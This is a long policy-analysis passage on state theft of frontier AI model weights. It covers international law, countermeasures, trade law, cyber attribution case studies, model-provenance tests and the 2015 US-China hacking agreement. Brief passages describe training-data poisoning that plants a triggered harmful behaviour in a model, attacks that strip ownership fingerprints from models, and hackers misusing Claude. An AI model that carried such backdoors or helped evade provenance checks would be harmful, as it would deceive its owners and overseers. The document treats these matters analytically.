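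Damage can also make the theft unlawful. If the thief wipes servers to hide its tracks or deletes the original weights, it causes the kind of disruption that the Tallinn approach treats as a violation. Austria goes further in its paper, in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*. It gives the example of a foreign ministry that finds spies in its network and has to shut down the whole system to clean it. Austria calls this a violation, although the spies broke nothing. By the same logic, a theft could become unlawful because an AI company had to take its services offline for a week afterwards.

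Hidden tampering is harder to classify. Kurosaki discusses attackers who corrupt training data so that a model learns to behave harmfully only in response to a particular trigger. The model is arguably damaged from the start, but its owner may be unable to prove it for months or years. Under the British approach, damage matters only if it is coercive. Braverman's examples include making hospital computers stop working and cutting off power to homes, so an outage at an AI company would probably count only if essential services depended on its models.

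The law is less clear if the weights sit on a military network. France suggests that penetrating military systems to compromise French defense capabilities could be a use of force. That might cover stealing a military model to learn how to defeat it, but it fits less well if the thief only wants to use the model. Governments have also long treated one another's official secrets as acceptable targets for spying. In 2015 hackers took records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, but a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work".

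Kurosaki argues that weights are different because the personnel records only contained information about a capability, while weights are the capability itself. The distinction is fair, but Kurosaki goes too far in claiming that a state that loses the asset loses the capability. The state keeps the capability but loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. The gap in the British position also remains when the AI is for military use. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and the three countries retrained AI models in flight. Kurosaki notes that if an adversary had copied the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling that a violation of sovereignty.

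### What the victim may do in return

The victim can use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, without showing any breach of law. Braverman's examples include economic sanctions, travel restrictions and exclusion from international groups, and a government can also expel diplomats. Kurosaki describes such measures as often inadequate. That seems too pessimistic for the United States, whose laws let it cut a foreign company off from American chips, banks and customers. But some sanctions would break a trade or investment treaty, so the government would need an exception in the treaty or some other legal justification.

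If the thief did break international law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful themselves. It might hack the thief's servers to delete the copy, or suspend a treaty that gives the thief's airlines landing rights. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set limits:

- The aim must be to make the other state stop and repair the harm.
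- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, and normally announce the countermeasure, though it can skip the notice in urgent cases.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats and embassies.
- It must end once the other state has complied.

Countermeasures are poorly suited to deterrence by punishment, because a government may not use them just to make an example of a thief. It may only press the thief to do what the law requires, which after a weight theft would presumably mean deleting the copy and paying compensation. This limit may restrain the victim less than it seems to. Outsiders cannot verify that a state has deleted every copy of a file, so the victim could insist for years that the thief had not complied. The thief would answer that its wrongful act ended when the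 copying did. *Scenario 09* gives that answer some support, since it concludes that the breach probably ended once the victim had expelled the diplomat and arrested the employee.

According to CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures has to prove that the conditions are met, and international courts tend to ask for clear and convincing evidence. If it blames the wrong state, its response may be unlawful. This makes punishing an innocent state more harmful, so a government in Baliga and colleagues' model needs to be more certain before it retaliates. Retorsion carries less legal risk because it is lawful even if the accusation turns out to be false.

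Allies may not be legally allowed to help with countermeasures. Estonia thinks states may take them on a victim's behalf, but France rejects the idea, and Canada does not think enough states have accepted it. Austria would allow it only for breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community, such as aggression or genocide, and stealing a model is not comparable to those. Each ally could still impose its own sanctions. Kurosaki points out, however, that parallel sanctions are not a joint finding that the theft was illegal, and any stronger collective response would need one.

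Kurosaki's paradox is that governments that kept the law loose to protect their own spying have left their AI companies without legal protection. But a loose law also helps the victim. If entering a foreign network without coercion breaks no rule, British hackers can look for the stolen copy, and perhaps delete it, without having to justify this as a countermeasure. Britain mainly gives up the right to respond outside cyberspace in ways that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty, and the chance to say that the thief broke the law.

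A state can also plead necessity, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. It must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and breaking its obligations must be the only way to prevent the harm. A government might argue this while terabytes of weights were still passing through a foreign server that it could disable. Once the thief has the copy, the peril is harder to call imminent, and Kurosaki considers the plea narrow and contested.

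### Trade law and a rare court order

Governments have made political promises not to steal secrets for commercial gain, such as the G20 norm cited in The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, but these are not legally binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) is binding, and its Article 39 requires member states to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of a closed model would normally meet these conditions.

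The argument that TRIPS forbids state theft starts from this duty. If a government must protect foreign companies' secrets from its own firms, it can hardly be free to steal those secrets itself, least of all to give them to those firms. Otherwise any member could evade Article 39 by having an intelligence agency do the stealing.

The usual reply is that TRIPS sets the protection each member must offer within its own legal system. If hackers in one country copy weights from a server in California, American law protects those weights, and the hackers' government has not failed to protect anything on its own territory. Article 39 doesn't mention espionage by governments, and a separate article lets members put essential security interests first in some circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. CCDCOE reports no consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets from foreign states,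 and considers it unclear whether a company whose weights were stolen could sue the spying state in a domestic court or bring a claim under an investment treaty.

The reply is convincing about the theft but less so about what happens afterwards. If the state gives the weights to a domestic company and the state's courts refuse to hear the owner's complaint, that refusal happens on the state's own territory, where Article 39 clearly applies. The owner would still have to prove that the company's model was a copy, and a state could avoid such a complaint by keeping the weights inside its intelligence service. Article 39 does not bind North Korea, which is not a WTO member.

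Courts have rarely restrained a state from using another's secrets, but the International Court of Justice did so in *Timor-Leste v. Australia*. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste, and took documents and electronic data. The two countries were in arbitration over a treaty on undersea oil and gas, and Timor-Leste alleged that Australia had bugged Timorese government offices during the treaty negotiations. In March 2014 the court ordered Australia to keep the seized material under seal and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case continued. It also ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the material in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the court never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

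The owner of a stolen model would want an order to seal the copy and not use it. But the court based its order on a state's plausible right to conduct an arbitration or negotiations without interference, including confidential communication with its lawyers, and not on any rule against spying. A company's trade secrets have no such connection to a legal dispute between states. Australia also admitted having the documents, whereas a state that had stolen weights would probably deny it. Both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States, China and Russia have not, so a case between any two of them would need either a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction or the accused state's consent.

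## Discovering a theft and proving who did it

Attribution begins when someone notices an intrusion. Investigators then collect technical traces, compare them with intelligence from outside the victim's network, connect the hackers to an agency, and judge what role its government played. The evidence tends to be weaker at each later step.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Google's security company Mandiant investigates breaches for its customers. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time from break-in to discovery at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. That figure includes many extortion cases, in which the hackers want the victim to know about them, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases they announced themselves. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, and intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network, lasted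 393 days on average.

The true figure for espionage is probably higher, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody discovered. But the figure measures time from the break-in, and the theft may come much later. The hackers might need weeks to reach the weights, and copying them could finally set off an alarm.

Investigators also lose evidence when an intrusion is discovered late. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion the first ten months are missing, including the record of how the hackers got in. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that the BRICKSTORM malware runs on network equipment with little storage and no room for ordinary security software, which leaves investigators few traces. Some hackers also erase logs. An AI company could therefore learn that someone had been in its network for a year but never establish whether they had taken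 the weights.

How hard anyone investigates a break-in depends partly on the damage. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, observe that there are more incidents than investigators, and that a company may ignore a break-in that did no obvious harm, or improve its defenses without asking who got in. Stealing weights does no obvious harm. Lindsay (2015) is more hopeful in *Tipping the Scales*, a paper on attribution and deterrence. Lindsay argues that hackers can easily stay anonymous when they attack small, poorly defended targets, but that an operation against a valuable target is more complicated, which gives them more chances to slip, and the victim will work much harder to find them. An AI company whose best model was stolen would presumably get all the help its government could give, but only if someone noticed the theft.

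### From technical traces to an agency

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Technical analysts work out how the intrusion happened, others work out what kind of operation it was, and senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why. Log files are good evidence of how a hacker got in, but rarely of the motive.

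Most technical traces come from hackers' habits. Hackers reuse servers and code because building new ones takes time, and this reuse lets analysts connect one break-in to another. Hackers also keep office hours. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, the indictment said the group had set servers to go inactive overnight, on weekends and at lunchtime, matching the business day in Shanghai. File names and settings can reveal the language a programmer speaks. Working hours and language are easy to fake, so analysts mainly use them to support conclusions reached on other grounds.

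Intelligence from outside the victim's network can be much more revealing. In 1998 American officials discovered that hackers had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA, universities and defense contractors, in a campaign the officials called Moonlight Maze. A military team added intercepted communications and human sources to the technical evidence. It also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. The team concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Rid and Buchanan think only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations this confidently.

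Private researchers can sometimes learn a lot about who was responsible without such sources. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike started from a nickname, "cpyy", that recurred in related break-ins. Registration records connected it to someone called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Hartley used the buildings, equipment and military hats in the pictures to trace the office to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, although they report that two other leading companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more skeptical of research into individual hackers. The method also depends on hackers being careless, and a service planning to steal a frontier model would probably choose more careful people.

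### Orders, tolerance and benefit

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin distinguishes the person at the keyboard from the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on the decision-maker's goal. Police who want to make an arrest need to identify the person, while a government that wants to sanction a state has to decide whether that state was responsible, which is partly a legal and political judgment.

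Contractors make it much harder to prove who was behind a theft. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking company, on GitHub. The files showed that it sold stolen data and hacking tools to Chinese police and intelligence bodies. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks at a ministry's request and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. It charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each hacked email inbox.

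If such a company copied an AI model's weights on its own initiative and then sold them to a ministry, the break-in might not count as the state's act under the legal test of instruction, direction or control, even though the ministry had created the market, tolerated the hacking and benefited from the theft. Technical traces would seldom show whether the state had ordered the theft, because the same employees could use the same servers for commissioned and freelance work. A victim's government could still punish the buyer, and that might be the more sensible rule for deterrence, since otherwise any state could avoid blame by paying after the theft instead of before it.

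Contractors are also a risk to the state that hires them, because it cannot be sure that their staff will keep quiet. The i-Soon files gave outsiders a view of Chinese hacking that few technical investigations could have matched.

Prejudice can lead investigators who have identified a hacker to blame a government without evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders even if the evidence didn't show it. American investigators who traced stolen weights to a Chinese engineer could make the same mistake about the Chinese government.

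Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that a government that has identified the culprit must still judge the operation's purpose and effect before it can choose a punishment, which takes more time and evidence. If a model's weights were stolen, the government would want to know whether the thief planned to study the model, run it inside one agency or give it to domestic firms.

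### Four standards of proof

How much proof investigators need depends on whom they have to convince. The standards can differ widely, as they did for WannaCry, a program that began spreading on May 12, 2017 and locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

Intelligence officers can work with attributions that are only probable. In June 2017, a month after the WannaCry attack, the *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with "moderate confidence".

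How certain leaders need to be about who stole the weights depends on how they plan to respond, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues. Expelling a diplomat by mistake is embarrassing, but wrongly sanctioning a large trading partner could cost billions. Rid and Buchanan add that governments decide for themselves when attribution is good enough to act on.

Allies and the public usually cannot see the intelligence behind an accusation, so they need either evidence they can check or a reason to trust the accuser. The US government accused North Korea of the WannaCry attack on December 19, 2017, at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached the same conclusion earlier that year, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump administration blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware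 attacks*.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, based on evidence that the defense can examine, but prosecutors can bring charges with much less. In June 2018, U.S. prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, and made it public that September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* describes email and social media accounts, shared code and North Korean internet addresses that connected WannaCry to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Park allegedly worked for a front company affiliated with Lab 110, part of North Korean military intelligence. He has not stood trial, so no jury has tested any of this. The same is true of most hackers whom American prosecutors accuse of working for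 foreign governments, because their own countries won't hand them over.

Gekker and colleagues write that the US government usually traces major operations to their source but finds it harder to offer proof the public will believe, so the accused state can still deny involvement. Four well-known cases fit this description fairly well.

| Attack | Became known | Formal US accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
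| Sony Pictures | Late November 2014 | December 19, 2014 | Under a month |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | December 19, 2017 | 7 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 9, 2018 | October 19, 2020 | 2 years, 8 months |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021 | 4 months |

Attribution in the Sony case was quick partly because the company called the FBI within hours of finding its computers wrecked. The FBI blamed North Korea on December 19 (DW, *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony*, 2014), but it convinced fewer people than it had hoped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons for blaming North Korea: the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, the internet addresses overlapped with earlier North Korean activity, and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media. All three compare Sony with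 older cases, so they could not persuade anyone who doubted that North Korea was behind those. The FBI withheld its other evidence to protect its sources. Several security researchers said publicly that they weren't convinced, and in January 2015 FBI director James Comey disclosed that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Korea used.

Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should publish more of their evidence, because doing so makes accusations more credible and lets outsiders check and add to them. But publication can also show hackers what exposed them. When Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and did not return to its usual level until nearly 160 days after the report.

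SolarWinds is the closest of the four to a weight theft, because the hackers copied information and tried to leave everything working. They hid their code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, which customers had been receiving since March 2020. Nobody raised the alarm for about nine months, until FireEye, a private security company, discovered the hack while investigating a breach of its own network. On January 5, 2021, about three weeks after the news broke, American agencies said the hackers were probably Russian, and in April the US government named Russia's foreign intelligence service. Private companies can do much of the work of discovering a theft and tracing it, but as the Stimson Center (2025) points out, only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically.

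These cases are weak evidence that the United States usually finds the culprit, because they are all famous for ending in an accusation, and such a list leaves out the failures. In three of the four, the victims also knew at once that something was wrong because their computers stopped working. The delays reflect politics as well as detective work. For example, about six months passed between the reported intelligence finding on WannaCry and the public accusation.

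### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

The long delay over Olympic Destroyer followed a deliberate attempt to frame North Korea. The program disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Games in South Korea, and early analyses pointed to North Korea, China and Russia. Microsoft's programming tools leave a small block of data in the programs they build, and the block in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in known North Korean malware, which looked like strong evidence. In March 2018 researchers at Kaspersky showed that the block did not match the code around it, because someone had copied it in.

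The forgery does not seem to have fooled American intelligence for long. Within about two weeks of the attack, unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that Russia's military intelligence agency was responsible. In October 2020, the United States formally accused the agency by charging six of its officers, and Britain blamed it too.

A false flag can therefore fool the public even if it doesn't fool intelligence services, since a few weeks of contradictory expert opinion may be enough to make the accused state sound plausible. False flags work best on people who see only the technical evidence. The British specialists interviewed for *Cyber Attribution* (2020) suggested combining technical and political expertise, for example by forming mixed teams or training technical analysts in political context.

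### Why stolen weights are a hard case

Stolen secrets often come to light when somebody uses them, as when a copied design turns up in a rival's product or a stolen document appears in a newspaper. But if a state uses its copy of a model's weights only inside its own agencies, a company that doesn't notice the copying when it happens may never find out.

When the thief is an insider, the hardest step is connecting that person to a government. An employee with legitimate access needs no malware and leaves no foreign servers to trace, so the usual technical clues are missing. Mandiant's median time to detection for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired by foreign companies, was 122 days, the same as for espionage. Once a company suspects an employee, it knows that person's name, but establishing a link to a government may require messages or payments that only an intelligence service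 can find. Even then, the proof may not satisfy a court. In the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, American prosecutors failed to prove a benefit to the Chinese state.

A government may also accuse a state only after free models have caught up with the stolen one. Suppose hackers copy the weights 60 days into an intrusion, the company discovers them on day 122, and the government then takes as long to accuse a state as it did after the SolarWinds hack. The accusation comes about six months after the theft. Epoch AI finds that free models take four months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. By the time of the accusation, the thief has had most of the benefit, and the victim country's leaders may see little reason to start a trade dispute over a model that anyone can now match.

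A late punishment could still deter the next theft. A state that plans to steal every new model has to worry about being blamed for stealing an old one while it is still using the latest. But late punishment can deter only if the victim's government cares about a theft that no longer matters much in practice, and keeps investigators on it for months or years.

### Recognizing a copied model

If a stolen model appears in public, its owner may be able to prove where it came from. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if both learned from the same data. But a modified copy keeps traces of the original's random starting numbers.

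*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models share an origin. It gives the probability that the models would look this similar if their developers had trained them independently. The test correctly identified every pair with a shared origin among all 210 pairings of 21 open models, and it still worked after further training. A second version withstands deliberate changes to the weights and differences in architecture, but it lacks the same exact guarantee about errors.

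This test needs both sets of weights, but a company that suspects a foreign chatbot can usually only ask it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents an alternative that compares only outputs. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those it flagged as derived were in fact derived, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

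Those results overstate how well the tests would work in a search for stolen weights, because thefts are rare. Suppose that one of 200 foreign models is stolen, and a test catches a stolen model 85 percent of the time but also flags 1 percent of innocent ones. It will flag about two innocent models on average. A flagged model therefore has only a 30 percent chance of being the stolen one, which is high enough to justify an investigation but far too low to justify an accusation.

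A comparison of outputs could also mistake distillation for weight theft, because a model trained on Claude's answers may sound like Claude. Comparing the weights should tell the two apart, since a distilled model normally starts from its own random weights, but the suspect company would have to hand over or publish its weights.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint in advance by training a model to give an odd, secret answer to a secret question. They can then test a suspected copy without access to its weights, but a thief who controls the copy can interfere with the test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A careless company that passes off someone else's model as its own would probably be caught by one of these methods. An intelligence service that expects the tests would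 be harder to catch, and it has no need to let strangers query its copy.

Even a perfect match proves only that one model came from another. The company running the copy might have bought it from criminals, or from a contractor like i-Soon. If the victim's government found the copy by spying on a foreign military server, it could be certain of the theft but unable to explain in public how it knew.

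### Whether AI will help hackers or investigators

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could make confident attribution impossible. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and nuclear deterrence has long depended on knowing who launched an attack. They suggest that AI might produce cyberattacks that are very hard to trace, or spread disinformation that hides the culprit. They give no case in which this has happened.

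AI agents may make thefts harder to attribute, because much technical evidence comes from human habits that agents don't share. An agent can work at any hour and write fluently in any language. It can also write new code for each operation, so hackers have less reason to reuse old tools. Mandiant has already seen malware that tries to avoid detection by querying a language model while it runs.

AI can also help investigators by searching more logs than a human team could read, and it may connect break-ins that nobody had thought to compare. Hackers who rely on a commercial model also leave records with the company that runs it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into other organizations. A state with its own copy of a frontier model would leave no such records, so one successful theft could make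 the next harder to trace.

Mandiant still blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 on ordinary human and organizational failures. AI has improved a great deal since, and nobody has published a good measurement of its effect on attribution. Most likely, technical traces will become less reliable while other intelligence keeps much of its value, because officials still have to approve an operation, pay for it and talk about it. That would favor governments with good spies, but it would also make their accusations harder to prove in public, since technical traces are the evidence they can most easily publish.

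A state planning a theft cannot be sure how much its rival's intelligence services can see. Lin considers this uncertainty essential to deterrence because a hacker can never be entirely confident of staying hidden, and without the risk of exposure, hackers could not be deterred.

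## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to hack companies for commercial gain. People who think political pressure can make a state steal less usually cite this case. The promise followed American accusations and threats, and Chinese hacking of Western companies fell steeply. But the fall began more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

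### The indictment and the threat of sanctions

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had exposed the year before. These were the first US charges against state hackers. The 31 counts covered thefts from five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, and from a steelworkers' union.

The case for calling this commercial theft rested on timing. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned Chinese firm. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's cost data and its lawyers' messages in 2012, during a trade dispute over cheap Chinese solar panels. The unit had also assigned an officer to do programming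 for a state-owned company, which included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry.

Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. In April 2015, President Obama nevertheless signed an order that let the US government freeze the property of foreign hackers and of those who profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a *Washington Post* report that officials were debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals and might decide within two weeks.

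Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit as president. On September 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". By then the two sides had held an all-night meeting and reached "substantial agreement". Fortune reported that the administration had put the sanctions on hold but could still impose them later.

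### What the two governments promised

The United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets, confidential business information or other intellectual property with the aim of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

The agreement covers only "cyber-enabled" theft, so an employee who walks out with a hard drive is arguably outside it. A government that buys from contractors can deny having known what they were doing. The last clause also permits theft for any purpose other than commercial advantage, including military planning. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) explains that the United States wanted this limit so that its own agencies could keep taking foreign military and commercial secrets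 for national security.

Xi's version was broader because it did not mention commercial intent, though that may just be loose phrasing. At the joint press conference, he promised through an interpreter that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

The agreement set up talks between ministers twice a year and a hotline, but no inspections and no penalties. Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of imposing sanctions. China did not admit to any past theft, which is one reason skeptics cited in The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* thought it had given up little by making the promise.

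In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted almost the same words. The G20 (2015) communiqué affirms that "no country should conduct or support" such theft and keeps the clause about competitive advantage. China made similar deals with Britain and Germany, according to The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*, and with Australia in 2017.

### The decline that FireEye measured

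The best public data on what happened next come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 network compromises from early 2013 to mid-2016, defining a compromise as successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were on American organizations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries.

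FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016, a fall of more than 90 percent. The decline began around mid-2014. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid embarrassment at the summit, but FireEye saw this as part of a decline already under way. It concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" rather than a turning point.

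The 262 compromises over 40 months average between six and seven new ones a month, so the chart's figure of 70 makes sense only if each intrusion is counted in every month it was active. The line could therefore fall because fewer hackers got in, because victims removed them sooner, or both.

FireEye's counts for the last few months before its June 2016 report are probably also too low, because some intrusions had not yet been discovered. If spies in 2016 stayed hidden as long as those Mandiant reported on for 2025, a median of 122 days, about half of the intrusions that began in February would still have been undiscovered in June. That delay cannot explain a decline that started two years earlier.

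FireEye's data also covered only its own customers and the systems it monitored. Its head of threat intelligence told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state or had economic motives. Still, a company that sells protection against hackers has little reason to exaggerate a drop in hacking. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that some security executives and government advisers also thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

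Some hacking continued after the agreement. In spring 2016 three groups broke into four firms connected with semiconductors, though FireEye saw no data leave the firms' networks. Another group had been collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye said it often could not classify such cases without knowing how the thief used the data.

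### The return of the theft

In March 2018 the US government finished an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The investigation found that China conducted and supported theft from American companies' networks, and President Trump ordered tariffs. In November the US trade representative's office (USTR) reported that the hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

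That update cites the security companies CrowdStrike, which thought Chinese state hacking was increasing in pace and volume, and FireEye, which said that dormant groups had become active again. Between mid-2017 and mid-2018, the apparent targets included firms in cloud computing, robotics and artificial intelligence. USTR had a stake in the conclusion because it was justifying tariffs it had already imposed. Some of its evidence is also weak, such as a survey of where incident responders believed attacks came from. But the security companies' observations are consistent with USTR's conclusion.

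In December 2018 prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. From about 2014 the group broke into managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computer systems, and used them to reach those companies. The campaign had victims in at least 12 countries, including Britain and Germany, and evidently continued after the 2015 agreement.

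In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this activity "violates the commitment" China had made. But the evidence of commercial intent was weaker than in the 2014 indictment, which matched thefts to particular deals with particular state firms. Rosenstein noted that many of the victims were in industries that China's industrial policy favored, which suggests a motive but doesn't show that any Chinese company received the data. The same group had also taken personal records on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which looks like ordinary spying.

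Outside experts disagreed about whether China had broken the promise. In April 2018, a commentary from CNAS, an American think tank, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly violated the agreement. That September, as Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reported, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia. The later study had more evidence to draw on, but the two also differ because the agreement's wording makes a breach hard to prove.

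### Why the hacking fell

At least five explanations compete, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions | A fall from August 2015, mostly in commercial theft from Americans | The fall began in mid-2014, with a further dip before Xi's visit |
| Military reorganization | Army hackers turn to military work while other agencies carry on | Army theft apparently fell, but the main reform came only in December 2015 |
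| Anti-corruption campaign | Side jobs for companies stop, but thefts that leaders want continue | Nobody has published counts that separate the two |
| Move to the civilian service | Army theft falls, and the ministry's share rises | The 2014 charges named army officers, while APT10 allegedly worked with the ministry |
| Stealthier methods | Investigators count fewer break-ins, but companies lose as much as before | APT10 reached many companies through a few providers |

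The sanctions threat cannot have caused the decline, which began a year earlier, though it may well explain why China signed, and perhaps the dip that summer. The May 2014 indictment fits the timing much better, since the numbers started falling within weeks or months. If American pressure was the main cause, though, hacking of Americans should have fallen more than hacking of others. FireEye's study cannot settle this because its monthly figures combine the United States with the 25 other countries. One group stopped attacking organizations in the United States but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another kept using the same tools against chemical firms in Germany, Japan and the United States throughout.

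The military explanation also has a timing problem, because China did not create the Strategic Support Force, which took over most of the army's hackers, until the end of December 2015. But Xi had been centralizing control of hacking since early 2014, and officers may have expected the reorganization. According to The Strategist, the army's signals intelligence department probably moved away from commercial theft as it built up its capabilities for war.

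Xi's anti-corruption campaign could also have ended a good deal of hacking, if army units were selling their services to companies. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports doubts that purely commercial theft was ever a priority for China's central government. On that view, Xi gave up something that mostly benefited local officers and state firms. This is plausible and fits the steel database, but the database shows only that a unit worked for a company, not whether the central government minded.

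Later evidence most clearly supports the move to the civilian service. In February 2016, CrowdStrike already saw a "mission shift" from the army to the security ministries and warned that economic espionage was not stopping, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In 2017, prosecutors charged people connected with Boyusec, apparently a contractor for the Ministry of State Security. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* describes the ministry's groups as quieter and more skilled than those before them. The move was not a simple transfer, however, because APT10 had been stealing technology since about 2006.

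Stealth probably also explains part of the decline in recorded compromises. If a group breaks into one service provider and reaches a dozen of its clients, that may count as a single compromise, or as none if FireEye doesn't work for the provider. But FireEye found no coordinated change of tactics across the 72 groups it followed, and it is unlikely that all of them began evading detection in the same two years.

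A sixth possibility is that China changed how it got the information. Brookings' *To Hack or Not to Hack* suggested that it might have switched from hacking to human spies, or to acquiring foreign technology lawfully, neither of which would break the promise.

Easily detected theft by the Chinese army did fall, probably because American exposure of the hacking and Xi's reforms both contributed. China's civilian intelligence service then carried on with methods that were harder to detect. Nobody can say how much each cause mattered, and the two may not be separate, since public embarrassment could have given Xi another reason to rein in the army.

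The pressure seems to have worked on operations that were easy to discover and trace. It did much less against careful ones, and a theft of frontier weights would presumably be careful. The targets were also less valuable. A state can give up pipe designs or a union's emails far more easily than a model that might put it ahead in AI.

### Why the promise fits AI weights poorly

The promise would forbid Chinese intelligence from copying the weights of a closed American model to help Chinese companies compete, but would permit copying them to write better malware or analyze intercepted messages. The same weights can be used for all of these purposes. When turbine blueprints are stolen, investigators can at least ask who builds turbines, but a general-purpose model is useful to every ministry and nearly every company, so investigators can infer almost nothing about the motive from the choice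 of target.

A government accused of stealing weights could always claim a security reason, and the victim's own government would have made that claim easier. The more American officials describe weights as a national security asset, the more weights resemble the secrets that both sides meant to leave open to spying.

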